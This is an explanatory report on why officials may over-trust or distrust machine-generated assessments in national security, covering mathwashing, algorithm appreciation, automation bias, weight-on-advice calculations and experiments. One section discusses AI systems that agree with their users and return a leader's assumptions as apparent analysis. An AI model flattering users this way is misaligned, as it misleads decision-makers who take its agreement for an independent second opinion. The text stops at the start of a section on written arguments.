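# False authority of algorithmic conclusions in national security decisions

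## What it means for a machine's conclusion to carry false authority

A machine's conclusion carries false authority when people defer to it more than its accuracy warrants because it is attributed to a machine. The conclusion may be a probability, a name on a list or a paragraph of prose, and in national security it may affect whether a government mobilises troops, detains a traveller or strikes a building. Officials, legislators and voters can all defer too much. They can also dismiss a sound judgment because software produced it.

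A label effect is a difference in how people treat identical content when its stated source is a machine instead of a person. For example, a deputy defence minister might receive a one-page assessment, signed by an analyst on the army's regional desk, that a neighbouring state's military exercise near the border has a 70 per cent chance of turning into an incursion within two weeks. If the same page were instead attributed to a forecasting model, any difference in what she believed or ordered would be a label effect. The effect might be large or nil, or she might trust the model less than the analyst. If she trusted the model more, she could be right to, since she may know that its forecasts have been more accurate than the desk's for years. Whether she would be wrong depends on facts about the model that are not included in the attribution.

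### The assessment chain

The minister has little chance of checking the page herself. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation in *AI and expertise*, an essay from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. Decision-makers rely on a service to collect information and make sense of it for them. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so both depend on people who recruit sources, photograph sites and intercept messages.

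The assessment chain is the series of steps from raw data through model, analyst and summary to the person who decides. A minister at the end of this chain does not see the satellite images or the model's settings, and in most weeks she does not see the analyst's full paper either. She has to judge the summary partly by who or what is behind it. This is sensible, but it also means that a label describing the summary's source can mislead her.

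The model in this example is a decision-support system, meaning software that offers assessments or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. Such systems differ a good deal. Artificial intelligence is finding new military and intelligence applications, as Grossman and Goldman (2026) report in *From Data to Victory*, and the phrase "machine-generated" now covers outputs with little in common:

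- A score ranks people or objects on a scale, such as 82 out of 100 for a shipping container. It means nothing for action until somebody picks the threshold above which officers open the container.
- A classification puts a thing in a category, for instance "mobile missile launcher" for a shape in an image. It can be wrong in two ways, by flagging a lorry or by passing over a launcher.
- A forecast attaches a probability to a future event. No single outcome can refute a forecast of 70 per cent, so its quality shows only over many forecasts.
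- A text written by a language model, say a summary of a week's intercepts, may contain no number at all, and its errors may lie in what it omits.

Evidence that people over-trust one kind of machine output does not necessarily apply to other kinds. An analyst who accepts an image classification without checking it may still read a machine-written summary critically.

It can also be unclear whether to label a conclusion as human or algorithmic. In the experiment used as the worked example below, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone the same advice, the average of 415 people's guesses. They told some participants that it was the average estimate of participants from a past experiment, and others that an algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true. Most assessments in a modern intelligence service likewise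 contain both human judgment and computation, and whoever writes the attribution at the foot of the page chooses which to mention.

### Mathwashing

People have long worried that mathematics can give a decision more authority than it deserves. One popular name for this, "mathwashing", dates from 2016. On 8 June of that year, the news site Technically Brooklyn ran an article on it by Tyler Woods, who took the term from Fred Benenson, a former vice president of data at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter. Benenson meant the use of words such as "algorithm" and "model" to hide a more subjective reality. His example was Facebook's list of trending topics, which many people thought was produced by an unbiased algorithm, although people helped compile it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2019), a law review article on algorithms and civil rights, cites Woods's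 article to support the point that models reflect their builders' design choices.

Later writers have stretched the word "mathwashing". *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) treats it as a synonym for "quantification bias", a natural tendency to trust figures over qualitative observations. Fioretti's blog post *Always beware of mathwashing!* (2020) repeats a definition of it as a widely held misconception that organisations can hide behind to escape responsibility. These usages mix what a presenter does with how an audience responds. Benenson's own sense is more useful because it covers only the presenter's act of describing a choice made by people as neutral because mathematics or software was involved. Mathwashing can fail if the word "model" doesn't impress the minister, and false authority can arise without it if the analyst explains every assumption and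 the minister still treats the figure as a measurement.

In a case like hers, somebody decided what counts as an incursion, and whether a patrol that strays two kilometres over the line qualifies. Somebody also chose which past exercises to train on, and how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught in time. Santa Clara University's *On biased humans and algorithms* describes datasets and algorithms as human artefacts, shaped by decisions about what to collect, how to categorise it and how to clean it, and uses the term "subjectivity" rather than "bias". In national security, according to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, engineers build values into an algorithm, expressly or not, when they set its initial weights and decide which outcomes to prioritise. The deputy minister is probably among the officials and government lawyers with little grasp of the technology, who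 the paper says will be less able to test those values.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes lectures for mathematics students, calls the belief that algorithmic outputs are neutral the "myth of impartiality". The criticism is sound, but showing that people shaped an output does not show that anyone has trusted it too much, because false authority concerns accuracy rather than neutrality. A forecasting model can be full of contestable human choices and still predict incursions better than any analyst on the desk, while a model whose designers made every choice publicly and in good faith can be useless.

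### Appreciation, aversion and automation bias

Psychologists have studied trust in machine advice under several names. Their findings come from different comparisons, though people often cite them as competing answers to a single question.

Logg and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving more weight to the same advice when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. To detect it, researchers give two groups the same advice, tell one group it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a person, and compare how much weight each group gives it. This design can reveal an effect of the label even when no one knows whether the advice was good.

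Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that would have improved the judgment, so a researcher must know that the advice was better to identify it. In the best-known experiments, published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. As Logg and colleagues describe the experiments, participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes avoided it but forgave similar mistakes by humans. Those who had not seen it perform chose the algorithm more often than the human. Other researchers later cited the work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues had not claimed.

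People discount nearly everyone's advice because they overrate their own judgment, so someone who overrules a model may distrust models or may simply trust herself. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations if they only have people choose between the model's conclusion and their own. They also need to test how people treat advice from another person.

Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated aid, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it fails to flag. Researchers test for it by comparing how people perform with and without the aid when the aid errs. These studies need not include a human adviser, so a finding of automation bias shows that people relied too heavily on a machine, but not whether they would have relied as heavily on a colleague. They may have been busy, or the aid may have been right the previous two hundred times, and either could lead people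 to over-rely on a colleague too.

One official can show all three behaviours in the same month. The deputy minister gives the 70 per cent estimate more weight because it came from a model. She drops the model after it misses one exercise, though its record is still better than the desk's. Then she overlooks a convoy in an image because the software raised no alert. These behaviours do not contradict one another, and they do not measure a single quantity called "trust in machines".

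### Weight on advice

The usual way to put a number on appreciation is weight on advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a second estimate. The weight is the share of the distance towards the advice that the person travelled:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight on advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. In the task that Logg and colleagues used, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds. Suppose someone first guesses 150, which is 13 pounds below the advice. The average weight on advice was 0.45 in the group told that the advice came from an algorithm, which gives a final estimate of 150 + 0.45 × 13, or about 155.9 pounds. The average was 0.30 in the group told that it came from other people, which gives 150 + 0.30 × 13,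 or 153.9 pounds. Attributing the same advice to an algorithm therefore raises the final estimate by about two pounds.

The measure has limits that matter outside the laboratory. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. People occasionally move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives results below 0 or above 1, and the experimenters reset these to 0 or 1. Someone who keeps the same estimate but becomes surer of it scores 0, so confidence needs a separate question. The measure also requires a recorded first estimate, and ministers seldom write down a probability before a briefing. Many of their decisions, such as whether to authorise a strike, are yes or no, so a researcher has to count how often people switch or how often they side with the recommendation.

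### Warranted and unwarranted deference

The two pounds of extra movement are a label effect, but whether they are an error depends on the true weight of the man in the photograph. He weighed 164 pounds. Our participant's first guess was 14 pounds off, and the final guess was about 8 pounds off under the algorithm label and about 10 under the human one. The group with the stronger reaction to the label did better. Had the man weighed 150 pounds, the same reaction would have made the estimate worse, moving a correct guess almost six pounds off instead of four.

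So the size of a label effect cannot settle whether anyone deferred too much. That takes a benchmark, the weight that the advice deserved. In the simplest case, where the errors of both the first estimate and the advice average out to zero and are unrelated to each other, a little algebra gives it. Write A for the average squared error of one's own estimates and B for that of the advice. If w is the weight on the advice, the expected squared error of the final estimate is (1 − w)² × A + w² × B, and this is smallest when

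w = A / (A + B)

If the adviser is exactly as accurate as oneself, w is 0.5, which matches the familiar rule of averaging one's own estimate with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the adviser's typical error is half one's own, B is a quarter of A and w rises to 0.8. If it is twice one's own, B is four times A and w falls to 0.2. When the official and the model draw on the same reports, their errors tend to coincide and the formula needs a correction, but the warranted weight still depends on relative accuracy.

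By that benchmark, the guessing experiment contains no false authority. According to earlier research that Logg and colleagues review, people move only about 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards advice on average, which is too little even for advice from one peer. An average of 415 guesses deserved more than half the weight. The algorithm label raised people's deference from much too little to somewhat too little. If the deputy minister instead has a poor model, with typical errors twice the size of her own, its advice deserves a weight of 0.2. If she gives it 0.45, and would have given 0.30 to a human adviser who offered the same figure, she has overshot by 0.25, and the label accounts for 0.15 of that. The remaining 0.10 is over-trust of a bad adviser, which she would also have shown a human analyst.

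The minister's deference can be defended. She cannot observe A and B, and the word "model" is a clue to them. Research going back to the 1950s has found that even very simple statistical formulas tend to predict better than individual experts, so it is reasonable for her to lean towards the algorithm when she knows nothing else. This seems right, so a person can defer more than accuracy warrants without being foolish. It is less clear how far this defence extends to war and intelligence. A formula can be shown to predict well when there are many similar cases and the outcomes are known quickly. But border incursions are rare, the adversary may change its behaviour on purpose, and a service may go years without learning whether its model was any good. Katyal describes collecting data before anyone can show that they are relevant as "reading tea leaves before the water has even boiled", and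 her examples include the prediction of terrorist attacks.

### Three claims under one heading

People who say that officials defer too much to algorithms may be making any of three claims, and the deputy minister's page shows how much those claims differ.

One possibility is that the label itself adds weight, so that an official believes an estimate of 70 per cent more firmly because a model produced it. The most direct test is an experiment that assigns the label at random and keeps the content identical. Real cases are poor evidence of this effect because a real model's output differs from an analyst's paper in content, format and timing as well as in its label. A positive result would still have to be compared with the benchmark in the previous section before it counted as false authority. The experiment also needs the right participants, since how members of the public respond to an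 estimate of a stranger's weight may not predict how a general responds to a list of targets.

A different claim is that uncertainty is lost as a conclusion is passed up to decision-makers. Suppose the model's full output gave a 70 per cent chance of an incursion, with a plausible range of 45 to 85, and included a note that the training data held only nine comparable exercises. The analyst changes the figure to "likely", using a verbal probability scale, an official list that ties such words to ranges of probability. She adds that her analytic confidence is low. Analytic confidence rates how sound the basis of a judgment is, which is separate from how probable the event is. For example, one can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. The summary keeps "likely" but omits the low confidence, and an aide then tells the minister that "the model predicts an incursion".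 This can happen without anyone lying, and even if the minister has no special regard for machines. Showing that it happened requires comparing the successive documents from a single case and testing what readers take from each version. Hedges also get dropped from assessments made without computers, so the loss counts towards false authority only if the machine origin makes it worse, for instance because readers take a bare figure from a model to be more exact than the same figure from a colleague.

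In the remaining claim, a spokesman cites the model after the government has already decided to mobilise. This is after-the-fact justification, which means citing an output to support a decision that the output did not cause and could not have changed. Models are easy to use this way. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposes rules for auditing the mathematical models behind policy, beginning with a check for rhetorical use. It quotes the modellers Hornberger and Spear, who warned in 1981 that "judicious fiddling" with a complex simulation's many adjustable parameters can make it produce almost any behaviour its owner wants, often with settings that look plausible. The paper also repeats a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams about a program that lets its user specify the decision first and supply the facts afterwards.

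Laboratory results on labels are of almost no use in identifying after-the-fact justification, in which officials cite a model's output for a decision they had already made. The useful evidence is dated records showing when officials made the decision, when they asked for the model run, how many other runs they discarded, and what they did on earlier occasions when the output contradicted their view. Their earlier responses matter because of a related habit, selective adherence, in which a person follows a machine's advice only when it matches a prior view. A minister who adheres selectively may still gain some confidence from an output that agrees with her, perhaps enough to act a week sooner. In after-the-fact justification, the output has no influence on the decision. The minister can even cite a model she privately thinks is worthless if she expects it to impress legislators or voters.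 Any undue deference is then the audience's, and a study of the minister's own beliefs would miss it.

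## Why people might trust a conclusion more because a machine produced it

At least five theories could explain why the deputy minister might give the 70 per cent estimate extra weight because it came from a model. They make different predictions about who defers and when, so researchers can test them against one another. Other theories predict that she will give the estimate less weight.

### Rules in place of trusted people

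One explanation comes from the history of numbers in government. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt impersonal rules when other people do not trust their judgment. On his UCLA page, he describes quantitative objectivity as a way to "confine and tame the personal and subjective".

Porter's example in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996) is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which helped to invent cost-benefit analysis. The Corps had cosy relationships with congressmen who wanted its dams and canals in their districts. From 1936 the law required it to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways disliked competition from public dams and waterways, so they sent people to hearings to attack the figures. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the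 rival Bureau of Reclamation each used its own method to calculate the benefits of a dam, got contradictory results and fought publicly for more than a decade. These fights led to uniform rules. Porter says the economists who later applied the rules held power through a "presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them work close to decisions on the assumption that the rules dictated the answer.

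Governments had used calculation in this way long before. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) describes the 1706 negotiations over union between England and Scotland, in which a compound-interest calculation fixed England's payment for Scotland's higher future taxes at £398,085 and 10 shillings. Ochigame thinks this was possible partly because public trust in the Church had weakened.

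Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, describe how nineteenth-century scientists turned to photographs and self-recording instruments to keep their own hopes and theories out of their results. Machines offered them "freedom from will". Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity and distinguish it from accuracy, which earlier makers of scientific atlases had pursued by using judgment to pick or draw a typical specimen. According to Galison's essay *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, a scientist following the new ideal would reproduce a yellow tint at the edge of a microscope image even though he knew that the lens had caused it. An image could therefore gain authority by becoming less accurate, which comes close to false authority as defined here.

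If this explanation is right, the minister should rely on the model most when her position is weak and her overseers are hostile, and a veteran whom parliament trusts should rely on it less. Porter cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy did not really need statistics. The explanation would be weaker if secure officials responded to the machine label as strongly as exposed ones, or if exposed officials responded as strongly in private as in front of a committee.

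The history is better evidence of why officials offer numbers than of whether anyone believes them. Porter himself remarks that hardly anyone ever thought statistics could remove discretion so simply. Railway companies could also make the Corps explain, at a public hearing, the sampling and interest rates it used to justify a dam, but few legislators can question a classified forecasting model behind a border warning in the same way. The model may therefore have the prestige of following rules without having faced the hostile questioning that forced the Corps to spell out its rules.

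### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies responses to media technology at Pennsylvania State University, attributes this added trust to a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. People who hold it assume that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and signs that the source is a machine trigger that assumption. Sundar suggests that people also assume machines have no motives of their own. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes one of his studies, in which it made no difference to people without the heuristic whether a travel agent was a machine or a human.

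In a defence ministry, the belief that machines have no agenda may matter more than the belief that they are precise. Suppose a regional analyst has warned about a neighbouring state for years and would enjoy being proved right. The minister knows this and discounts his warnings. She doesn't discount the same warning from a model, because a model has no career at stake. But if the analyst chose the model's training cases and decided what counted as an incursion, its output may still reflect his views. Sundar makes a similar point about privacy, that a machine may have no ulterior motives while the people who run it do.

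The heuristic also has a negative version, in which some people assume that machines cannot make nuanced judgments. A researcher who invokes the positive version whenever people defer to a machine and the negative one whenever they refuse can explain any result. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring people's beliefs before showing them the advice. *Machine heuristic* (2024) provides a seven-item scale for this, built from three surveys with 1,129 participants in all. The descriptions of machines it identified include "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

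People who score high on such a scale should react more to being told that a machine produced a conclusion, and the theory fails if low scorers react just as much. The reaction should also be weaker when the software has a human name and a chatty manner. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, found that people who distrust other people tend to be more positive about machines, though they studied content moderation. If the pattern extends to government, a leader who distrusts his own intelligence service would be among the most likely to over-trust its software.

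### A guess about the data

The minister may suppose that the model processed ten thousand intercepts while the analyst read fifty. Jennifer Logg, first author on the guessing experiment, calls people's expectations about how algorithms and humans differ their "theory of machine", and in an interview with Georgetown's McDonough School of Business she divides them into input, process and output. Input seems to matter a good deal to the public. In a survey experiment, *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* found that respondents consistently put the size of the data and the number of features among the most important things in an algorithm's design.

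The guess that a machine's conclusion is more likely to be right can be reasonable. Galison describes a 1996 review by two Minnesota psychologists, William Grove and Paul Meehl, who went through 136 studies comparing formal prediction with informal judgment. The formal methods did as well or better in 128 of them.

The minister's guess may still be wrong in a particular case. A model trained on nine comparable exercises is based on less evidence than its name suggests. It may also have used the same reports as the desk, in which case a minister who treats the model and the desk as separate sources counts that evidence twice.

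If this explanation is right, readers should stop giving the model's conclusion extra weight once they learn that the model and the analyst had exactly the same data. Any extra weight that remains needs another explanation, such as a belief that machines process the same data better.

### Which mistake is easier to defend

An official can follow a model without believing it, because if it turns out to be wrong, she can say that she followed the system. If she overrules it and it turns out to have been right, an inquiry will find both the warning and her refusal in the file.

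A little arithmetic shows how far this could go. Let q be the probability, in her own view, that the model is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following a wrong model, and V the blame for overruling a right one. If she cares only about blame, she follows the model whenever q × F is less than (1 − q) × V, which is the same as

q < V / (V + F)

If a decision-maker would be blamed equally for following a wrong model and for overruling a right one, she follows the model until she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If overruling a right model would bring three times as much blame, she follows it until she is 75 per cent sure it is wrong.

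Porter describes officials and researchers who use external standards to justify their choices to meddling outsiders. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the similar example of an employee who defers to algorithmic projections to avoid the personal consequences of being inaccurate. If officials defer for this reason, the deference should show in what they do but not in the probabilities they would state in private. It should increase when the system logs each time they reject its recommendation, and disappear when nobody will find out what the model's recommendation was.

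Concern for one's career can also lead people to override an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which workers know their own skill but their boss does not. Low-skill workers always predict worse than the algorithm, and high-skill workers always predict better. The company would do best if low-skill workers reported the algorithm's forecast, but doing so would reveal that they add nothing. So they sometimes override it to look skilled, even when this makes the forecast worse. A general who has built a reputation on his judgment may have the same incentive. Public hostility to algorithms could also push F above V, and Sunstein and Gaffe expect that agencies such as the US Department of Homeland Security might meet serious resistance to their use of algorithms. The blame theory therefore yields a prediction only once someone specifies who will judge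 the official and which mistake that audience punishes more.

### Conclusions that nobody can inspect

People struggle to dispute a figure when they cannot see how it was produced. If the minister doubts the analyst's paper, she can ask him why he dismissed the neighbouring country's announcement that its troops would go home on Friday. If she doubts the model's figure, she may have no way to find out how the model reached it. Galison makes the same point about criminal courts, where secret algorithms for identifying DNA or fingerprints weaken the defence because its lawyers cannot examine them.

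His essay also contains an example that is evidence against the theory. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford perfected a film that recorded the tracks of elementary particles but kept its composition secret, so the physicists who used it could never be completely confident that they understood what they were studying. Sunstein and Gaffe likewise list lack of understanding among the causes of algorithm aversion, and they treat the net effect of making algorithms interpretable as an open question.

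Both effects could occur if opacity removes specific objections without creating belief. A defendant can't refuse the court's algorithm, and opacity also keeps him from contesting it, whereas the minister can reject a figure because she can't examine it. Opacity should then raise deference mainly among people whom the rules or their superiors expect to act on an output unless they can fault it. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in a model's reasoning and showing that reasoning to only some readers. If the theory is right, those readers should reject more of the bad conclusions while still accepting the good ones. The theory is wrong if they accept more of both.

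An analyst's paper may also rest on a secret source whose name the minister will never learn, but a machine's conclusion differs in how much of the remaining reasoning she can question and whether she has the skill to do so. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders build intuition through practice and that automation bias erodes it by replacing judgment with deference. If so, commanders would become less able to contest a system the longer they used it. Testing that would require following officers over years, which a single experiment on labels cannot do.

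### Why the label might count against a conclusion

People often want to decide for themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe mention drivers who choose their own route instead of using an app, and professions have resisted calculation on similar grounds. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes Porter's account of nineteenth-century actuaries who insisted that a sound insurance company depended on "judgment and discretion". They had jobs and status to protect, but their warning that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors" was also fair. If twenty analysts rely on one faulty model, they all repeat its errors, whereas if they worked independently they would make different mistakes, some of which would cancel out. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat raise a similar concern about what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which shared models reduce the diversity of thinking among the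 people who use them.

A second source of aversion is the belief that experts know things a machine cannot use. Galison recounts that, from the 1930s, trained observers could sort the spectra of stars more accurately than any procedure that followed rules, and doctors learned to read brain recordings that early frequency analysis could not sort. These examples are too old to be more than weak evidence about current systems, but people may keep the belief even if the facts that once supported it have changed. It is probably strongest among specialists and in cases they find unusual.

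Specialists seem more reluctant to rely on algorithms. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes aversion as often stronger among domain experts, and in Logg and colleagues' study experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. These findings do not establish why experts hold back. They may be protecting their discretion or their reputation, or they may have a more realistic idea of what data the algorithm had.

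The machine heuristic may partly explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found that people judge algorithms' mistakes more harshly than humans' mistakes, a pattern Sunstein and Gaffe call asymmetrical forgiveness. Someone who expects a machine to be precise may take one error as proof that it is broken, but excuse a colleague's error as a bad day. If so, deference would start high and drop sharply after the first visible mistake.

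Errors are easier to see at the bottom of the assessment chain than at the top. An image analyst who checks the software's flags sees lorries labelled as launchers every week. When a minister reads a 70 per cent forecast of an incursion and none follows, that outcome alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If people distrust algorithms largely because they judge machine errors harshly, those who work with a system every day should distrust it more than the senior officials who read its conclusions.

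### A leader's assumptions returned as analysis

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who has written about how leaders and intelligence organisations judge an adversary's intentions, argues in a November 2026 opinion article in TIME, *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor*, that AI may return leaders' assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Others had raised related worries that autumn. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could help to trigger a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, thinks that AI could reinforce an existing inclination to act in a crisis, and that overconfidence could lead decision-makers to overestimate how vulnerable an enemy's forces are to a first strike.

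Yarhi-Milo's claim holds only if several conditions are met, one of which is that leaders or their staff consult AI on important questions. This is plausible but hard to document. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch describes an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area, but concedes that its extreme example of such influence is unprovable.

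The leader's assumptions must also affect the system's answer, either through the wording of the question or because the system tends to agree with its user. A researcher can test this without access to any leader by giving the system the same reports twice, asking once why the neighbour is preparing to attack and once why the neighbour is bluffing, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

The leader must then fail to notice where the conclusion came from. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, offers indirect support for this. Data analysts chose the option an AI agent leaned towards on 86 per cent of analytical decisions, and only 15 per cent of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. But a coin flip determined each lean, so the trial is evidence about deference to AI, not about whether AI echoes its user.

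A model that repeats a minister's own view could seriously mislead her if she takes it for a second opinion. Suppose she starts at even odds and her reading of the reports takes her to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Agreement from an independent source with equally strong evidence would justify multiplying the odds by 7/3 again, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. If the model has only repeated her reading, she should stay at 70 per cent, because the extra 14 points would come from counting her own reading twice.

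Even this would not show that a machine's answer carries extra authority, since leaders have always had aides who told them what they wanted to hear. Sundar's theory suggests that it might, because a leader who knows that an aide wants promotion can discount his agreement but may see no reason to discount the software's. This is the least certain step in the argument, and testing it requires the most specific evidence, a comparison between a machine and a human adviser who give the same agreeable answer. Without that comparison, we cannot rule out that a leader who embraced the output was showing selective adherence and would have welcomed the same support from anyone.

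The table shows where deference should be greatest under each theory, including the three that predict aversion overall.

| Theory | Who should defer more | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical objectivity | Officials with weak standing | They must justify a decision to distrustful outsiders |
| Machine heuristic | People who already think machines precise and impartial | The machine source is conspicuous |
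| Inference about inputs | People who do not know what data the model used | The model seems to have had more data than the human |
| Blame | Officials whose refusals go on record | Their overseers punish a failed refusal more than a failed acceptance |
| Opacity | People without the access or skill to check | They must act on an output unless they can fault it |
| Wish to keep discretion | People with little discretion to lose | The model advises on someone else's decision |
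| Belief in experts' special knowledge | Non-specialists | The case looks routine |
| Harsher judgment of machine errors | People who have not seen the model fail | Before its first visible mistake |

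## Experiments with the public: the same advice under a human or a machine label

Most tests of these theories use members of the public. In a typical experiment, people guess a number or read an argument, and the advice they see is randomly labeled as coming from a human or a machine. People tend to give a bare number more weight when it has a machine label, at least when the human alternative is an ordinary person. A machine label on a written argument usually makes no difference or counts against it.

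### Advice in the form of a number

The best-known evidence for algorithm appreciation comes from a series of experiments by Logg and colleagues. In the first, 202 people guessed the weight of the man in the photograph, and accurate final answers earned entry to a $10 raffle. The average weight on advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. Participants also rated how likely their guess was to be within ten pounds of the truth. Their average confidence rose from 71 to 80 per cent with the algorithm label, and from 71 to 75 per cent with the human label. An official who reacted in the same way would move further towards a model's figure, and feel surer of her final estimate, than if the same figure were attributed to a person.

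Later experiments used more subjective tasks. People forecast songs' positions in the Billboard chart, or predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date, and the label effect was about as large as before. A group of 119 researchers, mostly from a mailing list on judgment and decision making, expected human advice to get 0.14 more weight on average in the dating task, but it got 0.12 less.

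| Task | People | Machine label | Human label | Weight, machine | Weight, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Algorithm's calculation from past participants' estimates | Average estimate of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | An algorithm | 275 participants, combined | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | An algorithm | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
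| A man's weight, repeated | 102 | An algorithm | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Another visual estimate | 671 | Algorithm using 314 people's estimates | One of those 314 people, picked at random | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a numeracy test gave the algorithm's advice slightly more weight (a correlation of 0.21), and older people gave it as much weight as younger people did. The label therefore does not seem to work mainly by impressing people who are bad at maths.

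In the last experiment in the table, unlike the others, the two kinds of advice deserved different weights. One person's guess deserves a weight of about 0.5. If the errors of 314 people were unrelated, the average squared error of their combined estimate would be 1/314 of one person's, and the formula A / (A + B) would give it a weight of 314/315, or almost 1. People's errors on the same picture are partly shared, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but Logg and colleagues use 1 as their benchmark. By that benchmark, the combined estimate deserved about 0.5 more weight than one person's guess. People gave it 0.10 more, so they noticed that the algorithm was the better adviser but badly underestimated how much better it was.

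That is the opposite of false authority. But people could not have known that the advice was good, and the design gives no reason to think they would have given less weight to a poor algorithm with the same label.

### What the word "algorithm" suggests

Besides naming a human or a machine, the labels differ in how clearly they identify the source of the advice. "Another participant" plainly means one person's guess, while "an algorithm" could mean any system, including one with a database of thousands of photographs. Someone who gives the algorithm more weight may simply be guessing that it had more information.

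A rough comparison of the wordings gives no sign that people weighed advice by the amount of data behind it. If they had, they should have trusted a crowd of 275 more than a single participant, and the algorithm's advantage should have been smallest against the crowd. Instead, human advice got a weight of 0.21 when it came from 275 people and 0.35 when it came from one, and the gap between the labels was about 0.15 in both experiments. This is weak evidence because the tasks and participants differed between the experiments.

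Participants may still have imagined that the algorithm had other kinds of data, such as sales and streaming figures when it forecast a song's chart position. Logg and colleagues asked 226 people what an algorithm is, and 42 per cent described some kind of maths or equation, while 26 per cent described a step-by-step procedure. These answers suggest that people understood the word, but they don't show what data people thought this particular algorithm had.

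The third experiment comes closer to ruling out the data explanation, because all 403 participants read that the statistical model had no information that they would not receive themselves. They had to estimate how a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy. Before seeing the facts about the state, they chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. Among those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 per cent picked the model. Among those choosing between the model and themselves, 66 per cent still picked the model.

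Participants still preferred the machine when told it had no extra data, which suggests that assumptions about its inputs don't fully explain the preference. But the same description called the model "sophisticated" and credited it to experienced transportation analysts, while giving no credentials for the other participant. Some of the 88 per cent may have been choosing experts over a stranger. An experiment on the minister's problem would have to give the model and the analyst the same reports and describe both with equal praise.

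The drop from 88 to 66 per cent seems to reflect people's confidence in their own judgement more than distrust of machines. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, but people expected their own estimates to be more accurate than another participant's. Participants also chose before making any estimate of their own. Relying on a model would be harder for a minister who has followed a border dispute for years, because the minister would have to give up an existing view.

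### After people see an algorithm err

All of those participants chose or took advice without seeing how the algorithm had performed before. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed participants past forecasts by the algorithm, a human, both or neither, and then had them choose which to rely on. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat the human, because they forgave its mistakes less readily than the human's.

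The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues measured people's initial trust in algorithms, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how trust changes after an error. Logg's experiment on airline passengers reused materials from Dietvorst's earlier work, including the condition in which people see no past performance. In that condition, Dietvorst's participants were roughly indifferent between the algorithm and themselves, while two thirds of Logg's chose the algorithm. Initial trust therefore varies somewhat from sample to sample, but neither group began with a dislike of algorithms.

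Judging a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake can be reasonable. A fixed formula will repeat its error whenever the same circumstances return, but a person may have been tired that day or may learn from the experience. One error can therefore be better evidence about the formula's next forecast than about the person's. This defence fails when people can see the full record and it favours the algorithm. Some of Dietvorst's participants saw such a record and lost accuracy by choosing the human anyway.

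The pattern isn't universal either. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra from the late 1990s in which people preferred an argument on a logic problem when it came from an "expert system", an early rule-based AI, and still preferred it after seeing the system err. One reason may be that they were judging arguments, which can sound convincing even when wrong, whereas a missed forecast is hard to explain away.

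### Machine labels on written arguments

When an estimate comes without reasons, readers can judge little besides its source. Intelligence assessments normally include an argument, and the spread of language models has led researchers to run many experiments on arguments that people believe a machine wrote.

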